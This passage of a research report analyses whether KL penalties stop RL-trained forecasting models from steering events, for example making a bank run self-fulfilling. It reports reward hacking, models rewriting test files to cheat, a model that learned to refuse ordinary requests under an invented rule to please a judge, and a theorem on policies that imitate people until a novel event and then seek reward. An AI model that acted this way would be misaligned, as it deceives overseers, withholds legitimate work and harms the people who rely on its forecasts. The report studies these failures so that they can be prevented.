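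A small divergence does limit how common steering can become. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use a standard inequality in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* to show that the probability of any set of outputs can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. An average of 0.02 nats therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. For a behaviour that starts at 0.1%, an exact calculation gives a tighter limit of about 1.2% (this report's calculation). That is still 12 times the starting rate, and because it is again an average over all questions, the increase could come entirely from the few where steering raises the reward.

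Moya and colleagues also show that, when idealised training starts from the reference policy, the policy's divergence from that reference can't exceed the reward gained divided by beta. They stress that this limits how far the policy moves, not in which direction.

### What a stronger penalty costs

A large enough beta keeps steering near its starting share. At a beta of 1, steering in the bank example rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%. This protects against steering if it is rare in the reference policy and the reward gap is modest, and it works even if nobody recognises the steering forecasts. A later part of this report covers whether staying close to the reference policy is safe.

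The penalty also holds back honest improvements in accuracy. Suppose an event that nobody can influence has a true probability of 60%, and the reference policy's forecasts follow a bell curve around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Multiplying that curve by exp(reward/β) gives a narrower bell curve whose centre is 0.02/(β + 0.02) of the way from 40% to 60%. The table compares this shift with steering in the bank example. The last column is the average Brier loss due to inaccuracy, excluding the unavoidable loss of 0.24 for an event with a probability of 60% (this report's calculation).

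| Beta | Share of bank forecasts that steer | Centre of forecasts for the 60% event | Loss due to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 40% | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 43% | 0.036 |
| 0.05 | 1.1% | 46% | 0.028 |
| 0.02 | 28.8% | 50% | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 53% | 0.008 |

Limiting steering to about 1% requires a beta of 0.05, but the model then corrects less than a third of its honest error. At a beta of 0.01 it corrects two thirds, but it steers in nearly all its forecasts about the bank. The stronger penalty adds about 0.02 to the Brier loss on every question like the second one.

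The exact trade-off depends on these invented numbers. A strong penalty would hurt a model less if it started out more accurate, and a smaller steering gap would allow a weaker penalty. If the gap were 0.03 instead of 0.12, a beta of 0.01 would hold steering to about 2% and still let training correct two thirds of the honest error. The penalty works best when honest improvements earn more reward than steering or start out much more probable.

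Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit for checkers that only accept or reject answers. Suppose two kinds of accepted answer are equally consistent with everything the checker reports, but only one is right. Swapping which kind is right would leave the training record unchanged, so no method that relies on that record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the reference policy, so the same limit applies to it. They propose auditing some accepted answers. The closest equivalent in forecasting would be to check whether a high-scoring forecast only predicted the event or helped to cause it, for example by withholding some forecasts from readers and comparing the outcomes.

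Without such a check, developers who choose beta by forecasting score will tend to choose a low value. Lowering beta improves the score on both questions in the table, and the score doesn't show that one of those improvements came from bank runs.

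## Does actual training follow the KL formula?

The formula in the previous section describes the policy that training would reach if it could set every output's probability freely and continue until it could improve no further. *How to post-train on a surrogate* calls this a "simplifying assumption". Real training takes a limited number of small steps, and each step changes weights that the model uses for every question. Some developers also set the KL penalty close to zero or leave it out. These differences can make steering forecasts more or less common than the formula predicts.

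### Rare behaviour grows slowly at first

The formula multiplies the odds of steering by the same factor however rare steering was at the start. But training strengthens a forecast only when it samples one like it, so a rare forecast gains ground slowly. Consider a very simple model with one adjustable score for each of two forecasts, no KL penalty, and updates that follow the average over all samples. If q is the share of steering forecasts, their log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

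q(1 − q) × reward gap.

At a share of 0.1%, that is about 250 times slower than at 50%. If steering grows from 0.1% to half of all forecasts, about 89% of the training time passes before it reaches 1% (this report's calculation). Starting from one in a million, reaching half takes about 1,000 times as long but needs only a little over twice as much KL divergence. Rarity is therefore a much bigger obstacle in training than the formula suggests. The exact figures won't carry over to real models, because common optimisers rescale their updates and similar forecasts on other questions can help steering grow.

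*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of this kind. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, without a KL penalty, to earn high scores from a small judge model that reasoned before scoring. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers separately. Its grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The trained model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Both judges gave these answers high marks. The researchers don't know exactly how the strategy emerged, but a check after 500 steps would have given little warning of it.

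Gradient steps can also change the relative probabilities of outputs that earn the same reward, which the KL formula keeps fixed. Li and colleagues show in *Wrong the Same Way* that without a penalty, the more common of two equally good answers gains probability faster as long as both score above average. If 95% of the rationales for an accurate forecast are calm and 5% are alarming, training on historical questions could make the alarming ones rarer, even though they score just as well.

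### Shared weights link one question to another

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding an answer to one question can make that answer more likely on others. Li and colleagues studied this with a small transformer of about 100,000 parameters, which answered 64 multiplication questions using numbers from 2 to 9. Every answer was one of 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each one without sampling.

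For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. The researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's error rate fixed. They had first trained the model on examples that included a few of these wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right about 44% of the time, and about 13% of its rewarded answers were wrong, a share that would be the same at the KL optimum.

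In practice, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong changed a lot. Under GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, it fell by 0.103 when each wrong answer earned reward on only one question, and rose by 0.663, to a majority, when the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64 questions.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives a certain wrong answer with probability p on every question, and the checker accepts a fraction V of all its answers. On a question where the wrong answer works, it earns 1, which is 1 − V above average. Elsewhere it earns 0, which is V below average. If it works on a fraction u of the questions, the average push on it is

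p[u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V] = p(u − V).

The wrong answer therefore becomes more common if it works on a larger fraction of questions than the model currently passes. Since V rises as the model improves, training can make a wrong answer more common early on and less common later. A wrong answer that works on 60% of questions would spread while the model passes 50% of them and decline once the model passes 70%.

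Li and colleagues confirmed that sharing one model across questions was responsible by giving each question its own copy. The number of questions on which a wrong answer was accepted then made almost no difference. Even when the same wrong answer was accepted on every question, the separate copies gave it less often than before training and reached 96% accuracy.

Whether training amplifies a wrong answer also depends on which questions the model already gives it on. In the main experiment, the model gave each wrong answer mostly on questions where the checker accepted it, so training on the other questions did little to discourage it. Under GRPO, training began to amplify a wrong answer once the checker accepted it on about 27% of questions. In a separate experiment, the model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every question, and training suppressed it unless the checker accepted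 it on all of them.

Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, could reverse the result. The table shows the change in the share of rewarded answers that were wrong at several learning rates. The "exact" runs calculated the average update over all possible answers instead of sampling.

| Training and learning rate | Wrong answer works on one question | Wrong answer works on all 64 |
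|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO, 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |
| Exact, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Exact, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Exact, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Widely accepted wrong answers did better than narrowly accepted ones in every row, but only the larger steps clearly made the widely accepted ones more common. The +0.028 is within its margin of error, and much of it comes from one run that went badly wrong. At the largest learning rate in the table, even wrong answers accepted on only one question became more common, and accuracy on those questions collapsed.

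Li and colleagues found that the influences the simplified calculation leaves out were about as large as those it includes, so they use it to predict only the direction of the effect, not its size. They also planted the wrong answers themselves, and each was a single string, whereas a habit such as alarmism can take many forms. Nobody has tested whether this mechanism predicts how habits spread in a large language model.

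### What happens when developers add a penalty

In the same multiplication task, a strong KL penalty brought the model back to the formula's prediction but made it less accurate. When each wrong answer worked on only one question, training without the penalty reduced the share of wrong answers and reached an accuracy of 0.978. With a beta of 0.3, the share didn't change and accuracy was only 0.821. The penalty had stopped training from improving the model's original mixture of right and wrong answers. It would help if training made the mixture worse.

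Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty stops a model from exploiting a judge. They trained the same Llama model against a judge that gave scores without reasoning, with beta set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every setting. The model scored well with the judge it trained against, while its grades from the larger model got worse. They tested only one policy and one judge, so other combinations might behave differently.

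Even the largest of those penalties may have been weak. The training used GRPO's standard step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation, so beta has to be compared with the rescaled rewards. If one kind of answer consistently scored one standard deviation above another, the formula would still multiply its odds over the other by about 22,000 at a beta of 0.1. The experiment shows that penalties of this size were inadequate, but not whether a much stronger one would have worked.

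The same rescaling would weaken the KL penalty's restraint on steering. In the bank example, the standard deviation of the rewards is roughly 0.2, so dividing by it makes the reward gap of 0.12 about five times larger. A beta of 0.05 then acts like a beta of 0.01. If 0.1% of forecasts steer before training, the share at the optimum would be about 99% instead of 1.1% (this report's calculation). Readers therefore can't tell much from a published beta unless the developer also reports how training scaled the rewards.

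A penalty did help in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The researchers trained small Qwen models on school mathematics questions, with another language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage of each model's test answers that matched the correct ones. It includes gradient regularisation, the researchers' alternative to the KL penalty.

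| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model became almost useless. Models fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Such text is probably very rare under the reference policy, unlike an alarming paragraph about a bank, so the penalty's success here may not carry over to steering.

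Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes in the reward instead of distance from the reference policy. It favours policies whose reward wouldn't change much if their weights changed slightly, on the theory that a judge's mistakes often produce narrow peaks of high reward. The researchers warn that it could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. Steering might well form a broad region of high reward, since many differently worded warnings could start the same bank run. Nobody appears to have tested gradient regularisation on forecasts that influence events.

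The researchers also tried replacing the reference policy with the current policy at intervals during training. For a one-billion-parameter model that summarised posts, this raised the share of summaries that a separate reward model scored above human-written ones from 62% to 78%. But it also lets the model move further from the original. They calculate that the optimum after several rounds is the same as under a single penalty with beta divided by the number of rounds. Five rounds at a beta of 0.05 would therefore allow as much steering as one penalty at 0.01.

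Developers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. According to the same paper, the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, partly because it slows training and may not improve results, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Forecasting also has a rule-based reward, so a developer who followed GLM and Olmo would train a forecaster without a KL penalty to keep it close to its pretrained behavior.

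### Inherited errors and amplified cheating

Leaving out the KL penalty does not always lead to more reward hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used GRPO without a KL penalty to train models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks. The original tests, which averaged about three per task, sometimes accepted wrong programs. Zhang compared training on those tests with training on about 105 tests per task.

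In the main model, 14.5% of rewarded programs failed the larger set early in training and 15.2% late in training. In the other two models, this share stayed flat or fell. Zhang found no growth when training lasted twice as long. The models also wrote such programs before reinforcement learning, mostly on the tasks where a check before training had indicated they would. After 400 steps, training on the weak tests had lowered the main model's accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points, and Zhang could rule out a drop of more than about 0.75 points.

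For the main model, only about half of the programs that failed the larger test set were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. Zhang planned the accuracy comparison in advance, but treats the explanation that training merely selected existing errors as exploratory.

Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite in the number puzzle described earlier. Cheating was rare in the fine-tuning data but became more common until one model cheated on most problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how many tasks each exploit works on. Each wrong program in Zhang's study passed the tests for a particular task, whereas rewriting the test file worked on every puzzle. Li and colleagues haven't measured this in either study.

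The reward gap could also explain why the two results differ. A wrong program that passes Zhang's weak tests earns the same reward as a right one, so training usually doesn't favor it. In the number puzzle, a rewritten test passes every time while an honest attempt can fail, so cheating earns more reward on average. But some evidence from Zhang's main experiment counts against this explanation. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set. Training therefore had some opportunity to amplify the wrong programs, but their share didn't grow.

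Steering forecasts also get more reward than ordinary ones, but the margin is much smaller than it was for cheating in the number puzzle, so they could take far longer to become common.

Rewarding one kind of bad answer can also change behaviour well beyond the training task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reasoning models became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning rewarded them for inaccurate answers in narrow subjects. The effect was substantially stronger in models without safety training, which suggests that the starting model matters. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models learned to exploit their rewards without becoming as broadly misaligned.

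### Which forecasting habits could spread?

None of these experiments trained a model on forecasts that could influence events, so any conclusion about steering is an inference. Training is most likely to spread habits that earn reward on many questions. A habit of overconfident alarm could earn reward on forecasts about banks, shortages and share prices, and each success would strengthen it on the other topics. A remark about the queue outside one bank could help only on that bank's question, so training would have fewer chances to sample it, and success on other questions would do little to reinforce it.

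Training also favors alarm only if it doesn't lose too much on questions where readers have no influence. In the bank example, exaggerating a forecast from 0.3 to 0.9 gains 0.12 if depositors respond but loses 0.36 if they don't. A model that exaggerated equally often on every question would benefit on average only if readers responded on more than 75% of them. If it exaggerated ten times as often on questions where readers respond, those questions would need to make up only about 23% of the total (this report's calculation). A model that learned to tell the two kinds of question apart could benefit from steering even if readers responded on a smaller share, as the puzzle experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggests.

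Persuasive wording may spread more easily than exaggerated numbers, because it doesn't worsen the score when readers can't affect the event. Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of failing and the model forecasts 0.8. If an alarming rationale raises the chance to 90%, the expected Brier loss falls from 0.16 to 0.10 with the forecast unchanged. The same tone in a forecast about rain doesn't affect the score, so training on weather questions would do little to discourage it. If the bank were likely to survive, a reassuring rationale could lower the loss in the same way. The habit rewarded on the widest range of questions might therefore be arguing forcefully for whichever outcome the forecast already favours.

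Reward can also reinforce a style that merely accompanies good answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes this in training on human preferences, where people's choices between responses don't separate quality from bias. In one example, a model learned to overuse the word "AI" because the responses people preferred contained it. If a model's better forecasts came with more forceful rationales, training could reinforce the forcefulness too, even before any reader had acted on the forecasts.

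A KL penalty would slow the spread of persuasive wording that earns extra reward on live questions. But if most training questions concerned events that readers can't influence, training without a penalty might make exaggerated numbers rarer everywhere, including in forecasts about banks. A strong penalty would then preserve some of the exaggeration the model had learned from people, much as it preserved wrong answers in the multiplication task.

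## Does staying close to an imitation of people rule out steering?

A policy that stays close to an imitation of people can still steer. Some human forecasters steer, so even a perfect imitation of people would sometimes do so too. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the reference policy only approximates the people whose writing it learned from, so it gives some probability to things they would never do. Reinforcement learning, they argue, can find and amplify those things.

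### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues first consider a trusted person who always puts a coin down tails up. An imitator has watched this many times but can't be certain it will continue, so it gives heads a probability of 1% (an invented figure). The divergence of the person from the imitator is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks very good. If the trained policy then copies the imitator exactly, its KL penalty is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes produces heads and the person never does.

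This is possible because KL divergence averages over the outputs of whichever policy is written first. Pretraining averages over what people wrote, so a model's loss rises only slightly if it gives some probability to things nobody would write. The penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own samples. Both divergences can be small while the policy's divergence from the people is infinite. Training could raise heads to 10% of the policy's outputs with a penalty of only 0.14 nats.

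### Why more data may not close the gap

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that enough human text would remove the imitator's uncertainty, at least for an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. This predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the behaviour observed so far. A program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of length, so simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones. The predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

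Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Write ξ for the predictor, U for the function that turns a history into a total reward, and K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. For any reward v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that expects more than v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ(h)) + d.

Here ξ(h) is the probability the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The printed theorem has a slightly looser bound than its proof. The limit covers everything the policy does from then on, however long it runs.

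The proof has three steps:

1. Take any program that imitates people, and add an instruction to switch to a policy with reward above v once E has happened. The addition takes at most Δ bits, so the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
2. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of earlier data can favour one over the other.
3. When E happens, the altered programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the predictor's belief, and they all expect reward-seeking from then on. A policy that seeks reward therefore pays at most Δ bits in total.

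If Δ were 20 bits, the KL divergence would be about 14 nats, however long the policy then ran. Cohen and colleagues don't estimate Δ, and a real search program might need hundreds or thousands of bits, which would make the limit much less alarming.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and some always remain. Even if a model has read every forecast up to 2039, the arrival of 1 January 2040 will still be a new event, and it takes few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy could imitate people until such an event, without incurring a KL penalty, and then start steering.

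For a forecaster, U could be the negative Brier score, which takes very little code to write. A near-perfect average score on truly uncertain events requires making them less uncertain, as in the earlier bank-run example, where the best forecast made a run certain. Theorem 1 therefore applies to steering in principle, but it proves only that a suitable policy exists, not that training would find it.

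Real imitators may also be less uncertain in unfamiliar situations than the ideal one. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied neural networks that imitated experts on robot-control tasks. The networks became more certain in situations far from the demonstrations. The KL penalty then pulled policies hard toward poor guesses and made learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a reference policy that becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations, the same property that Theorem 1 relies on. Because these networks controlled robots, the result doesn't settle whether language models also become more certain on unfamiliar questions.

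Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. A total variation limit of five percentage points would let a policy give 5% probability to an action that a perfect imitator never takes, whereas a KL limit would forbid that action.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether this kind of exploitation is possible with a language model. They used Mixtral, an open model, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy for the teacher. A classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward.

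The researchers had trouble setting a fixed penalty. Either the policy found a strategy whose high score far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They instead gave each teacher a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole transcript of 256 tokens.

The teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student then tended to give them too. The classifier scored an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the transcript. Most of its KL divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, the base model gives more of them a high probability, and continuing them adds almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to make empty replies certain, but it used nearly all 10 to make them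 more likely.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, the policy can always do something that the base model does only once in 22,026 transcripts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the base model that imitated them.

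The 2024 experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows a policy redirecting an imitator into a simple habit, but the habit didn't depend on an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't confirmed that the best-scoring behaviour is usually simple. They also didn't test forecasting. An alarming report about a bank needs new sentences throughout, unlike silence, which repeats exactly. Still, opening with alarm probably makes further alarm more likely under the reference policy, so much of the KL penalty could again come at the start.

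### Total divergence and divergence per token

The KL divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, a standard result that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses to study what reinforcement learning changes. This total and the average per token can give developers opposite impressions. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the transcripts to 512 tokens without changing the total KL budgets, the budget per token halved. But the teacher's silent turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the transcript came after the switch.

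The same per-token average would make steering hard to see. In the earlier bank example, raising steering from 0.1% to half of all forecasts took 2.8 nats of KL, which is less than 0.006 nats per token when spread over a 500-token report. *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that models trained with GRPO stay close to the base model at most token positions, so we should expect a low average even if a few decisive words have changed.

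The choice also affects how strongly the penalty acts in training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends averaging over tokens, because a summed penalty grows with length and can favour short outputs. But averaging over 500 tokens makes the penalty on the total KL 500 times weaker, unless training scales down the reward signal too. A beta of 0.05 would then act like a beta of 0.0001, which would barely restrain steering in the bank example.

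Some implementations miss part of the total for another reason. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular method that computes a separate penalty for each token and adds up the gradients. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that this method penalizes a token only for its own divergence, while the full gradient also penalizes it for the divergence of the tokens that follow. An ominous opening sentence could therefore avoid part of the penalty for the unusual text it leads to.

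*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that a penalty on each token favours changing only the final answer, since a short answer has few tokens to penalise. A forecaster would then reason as usual but give an extreme number. But the penalty for this is small only if the reference policy sometimes writes that number after that reasoning, so changing the reasoning can incur a smaller penalty than changing the number alone. If 0.1% of the reference policy's rationales lead naturally to 0.9, always writing one of those rationales adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence. If the reference policy writes 0.9 after a calm argument for 0.3 only once in 100,000 times, always writing 0.9 after such an argument adds 11.5 nats.

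### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator hands control to the demonstrator.

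The table shows an invented case in which three equally plausible models of a human forecaster remain.

| Forecast | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 90% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 9.9% | 3% | 5.6% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.37% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, which leaves 0.37% for reinforcement learning to amplify. The pessimistic imitator rules out 0.9 and asks for help 7% of the time.

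The imitator gives each action the minimum probability that any of its kept models assigns, so if one of those models is accurate, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a policy within a KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. The imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones. The chance that it always keeps the accurate model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's starting weight. A smaller α is safer, but the imitator then keeps more models that can disagree, so it asks for help more often.

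In a toy example from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, an imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It began with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times, and no client left. Three eighths of the steps involved a client, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations (this report's calculation).

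The general guarantee is much weaker than this result. It limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so requests must eventually become rare. For the travel agency, that limit is about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight (this report's calculation), which is too large to be useful for any run of realistic length. The guarantee also requires one of the candidates to be an accurate model of the demonstrator. Nobody can compute the imitator for models as complex as language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on this where a failure would be catastrophic.

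A learner may need some help to avoid catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general a learner must either keep asking a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is learnable in a standard sense, the rate of asking can fall to zero. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to learners that must also earn high reward, but their guarantee measures success against the mentor, so a learner could meet it by matching a mentor who steers.

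Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a more practical method related to the pessimistic imitator. It draws an output from one of several models and tends to reject it if too few of the others give it a similar probability. If it accepts nothing within a set number of attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most the number of attempts allowed times the average risk of the safest models. The developer has to decide how many models to count as safe, but doesn't need to know which ones they are.

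This could work well for bare forecasts, because different models often give the same number. It would be harder to apply to written rationales, since even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text. The method also offers no protection if every model has the same harmful tendency, which is a concern for forecasters pretrained on similar web text.

### Human forecasters steer too

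The pessimistic imitator can rule out only what its demonstrators never do. Central banks, short sellers and campaigns publish forecasts partly for their effects, so an accurate imitation of forecasters in general would include steering. Reinforcement learning could then amplify that steering without exploiting any error in the imitation.

A developer could choose better demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues require them only to avoid the particular outcome that worries the developer, not to be trustworthy in every way. But whether a forecast steers depends on what happens after publication. An honest analyst who overestimates the danger to a bank may start a run, so choosing demonstrators with good intentions would not rule out steering.

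Commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, raised a common objection to the remedy, that it would stop an AI from doing anything people couldn't do. One noted that a person can reward a win at chess without being able to find the moves. The objection is weaker for forecasting, because a forecaster's output can be an ordinary number such as 0.37, and its skill lies in matching numbers to questions. But a forecast that steers events can also be an ordinary number, such as 0.9, so a limit loose enough to let a model forecast better than people may also let it steer.

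Another commenter suggested checking whether outputs look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. For forecasts, this could mean comparing, across many questions, how often the model and human forecasters predict that a bank is likely to fail. The suggestion is untested, and a difference could also mean that the model was more accurate.

### What would a cleaner reference policy need?

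The penalty could keep steering forecasts rare if the reference policy seldom made them to begin with. In the bank example, keeping steering below 1% at the KL optimum requires a starting share below about one in 1,100 if beta is 0.05, one in 40,000 if it is 0.02, and one in 16 million if it is 0.01 (this report's calculation). Showing by sampling that a model meets the strictest limit would take about 48 million forecasts with no steering. The reference policy must also stay fixed. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses a moving average of the policy itself as its reference, so staying close to that reference wouldn't keep a model close to its starting point.

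Developers could filter the training text to remove forecasts by people with a stake in the outcome and accounts of forecasts that caused what they predicted. Filtering helped in the earlier experiments by Tice and colleagues, who removed most discussion of AI, and by Khalifa and colleagues, who removed a few examples of cheating. But forecasts that steer outcomes would be harder to find, and removing the history of bank runs would also remove knowledge that a model needs to forecast them honestly.

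Fine-tuning on sealed forecasts instead removes the incentive to steer, because a forecaster can't improve its score by influencing readers if nobody can read the forecast until the event is over. Developers could then choose the most accurate examples without favouring steering. The examples would have to include sealed rationales as well as numbers.

A model trained on sealed examples would still learn some honest mistakes, which could steer outcomes once published. It would also have no examples of how these forecasters behave when people are reading their forecasts. If a prompt then mentions that depositors will see the forecast, the situation is new to the model and very simple to describe, which is the kind of event Theorem 1 concerns.

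A developer could avoid this by never telling the model which forecasts will be public. But the model would then have to ignore readers' reactions even when an accurate forecast should account for them, as in the earlier traffic example. Withholding this information also wouldn't remove the reward for steering if people could still read and act on the forecasts, even with a reference policy that had no tendency to steer at the start.

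## What have language models trained to forecast shown so far?

Training on real outcomes has made language models more accurate forecasters. The studies so far have measured accuracy and calibration but not influence, so it is unknown whether this training also makes models steer events. Steering also had little chance to earn reward in these studies, since none of them describes showing forecasts to readers before the outcomes were known.

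### The systems and their results

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. The first runs used 10,000 questions, and later runs added about 100,000 software-generated ones. Each prompt included news headlines from before the prediction date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. The researchers tried standard GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, and ReMax, which compares each reward with a learned baseline. The best system combined seven forecasts from a ReMax model and had a Brier score of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. The untrained model scored 0.215, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

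*AlphaBet* trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive, run calculations and forecast the same event on several dates. It used 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, which provided 3,965 forecasting tasks. The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool calls. On later events, training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. These scores can't be compared with those for the 14-billion-parameter model, because most of the questions had more than two possible answers and this version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them.

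Most of the improvement came from how the model set its probabilities, not from which articles it found. When the researchers gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Articles the trained model found improved other models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. With no articles, the trained model still scored 0.035 better than the untrained one. Training therefore changed how the model turns a question into probabilities, and learning to influence outcomes through probabilities alone would change the same thing.

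*FutureWorld* trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on live questions. Each evening it collected 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The models searched the web and made forecasts, and the following evening the system looked up the outcomes and updated the models with GRPO. After eight days, the models were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions. On a separate benchmark, some trained models beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days, though that benchmark ran for only five days with at most 50 questions a day.

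*FutureWorld* also describes a larger system from the forecasting company Mantic, which trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 historical questions using GRPO and a Brier reward. The paper's description does not include beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty.

| System | Outcomes settled before training? | Algorithm | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* | Yes | GRPO, modified GRPO, ReMax | Beta starts at 0.005, and the reference policy is reset during training |
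| *AlphaBet* | Yes | GRPO without dividing by the spread | None (beta is 0) |
| *FutureWorld* | No | GRPO | Its training settings list no beta |

### Could the forecasts have changed anything?

The 14-billion-parameter model trained "online" only in the sense that it saw each question once, in date order. The outcomes were settled before training began, so the model could not earn extra reward by steering them. *AlphaBet* also trained on settled outcomes, and its proof that the reward favours honest forecasts explicitly assumes that outcomes don't depend on the policy.

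*FutureWorld* made its forecasts before the events, so influence was at least possible. Its reward is

reward = −(p_{q,k} − z_q)²,

where p_{q,k} is the model's k-th forecast on question q, and z_q is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The outcome z_q has no label k, so all four forecasts on a question are scored against the same outcome. *FutureWorld* stores the forecasts until the next day and doesn't mention publishing any of them. If nobody read them, they gave steering no more reward than historical questions do. "Live" here means that the outcome is still unknown, not that the forecast has an audience.

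Even if a developer published one of the four forecasts at random, a lone forecast of 0.9 in the bank example would score 0.135 below the group's average (this report's calculation), much as in the earlier group of eight.

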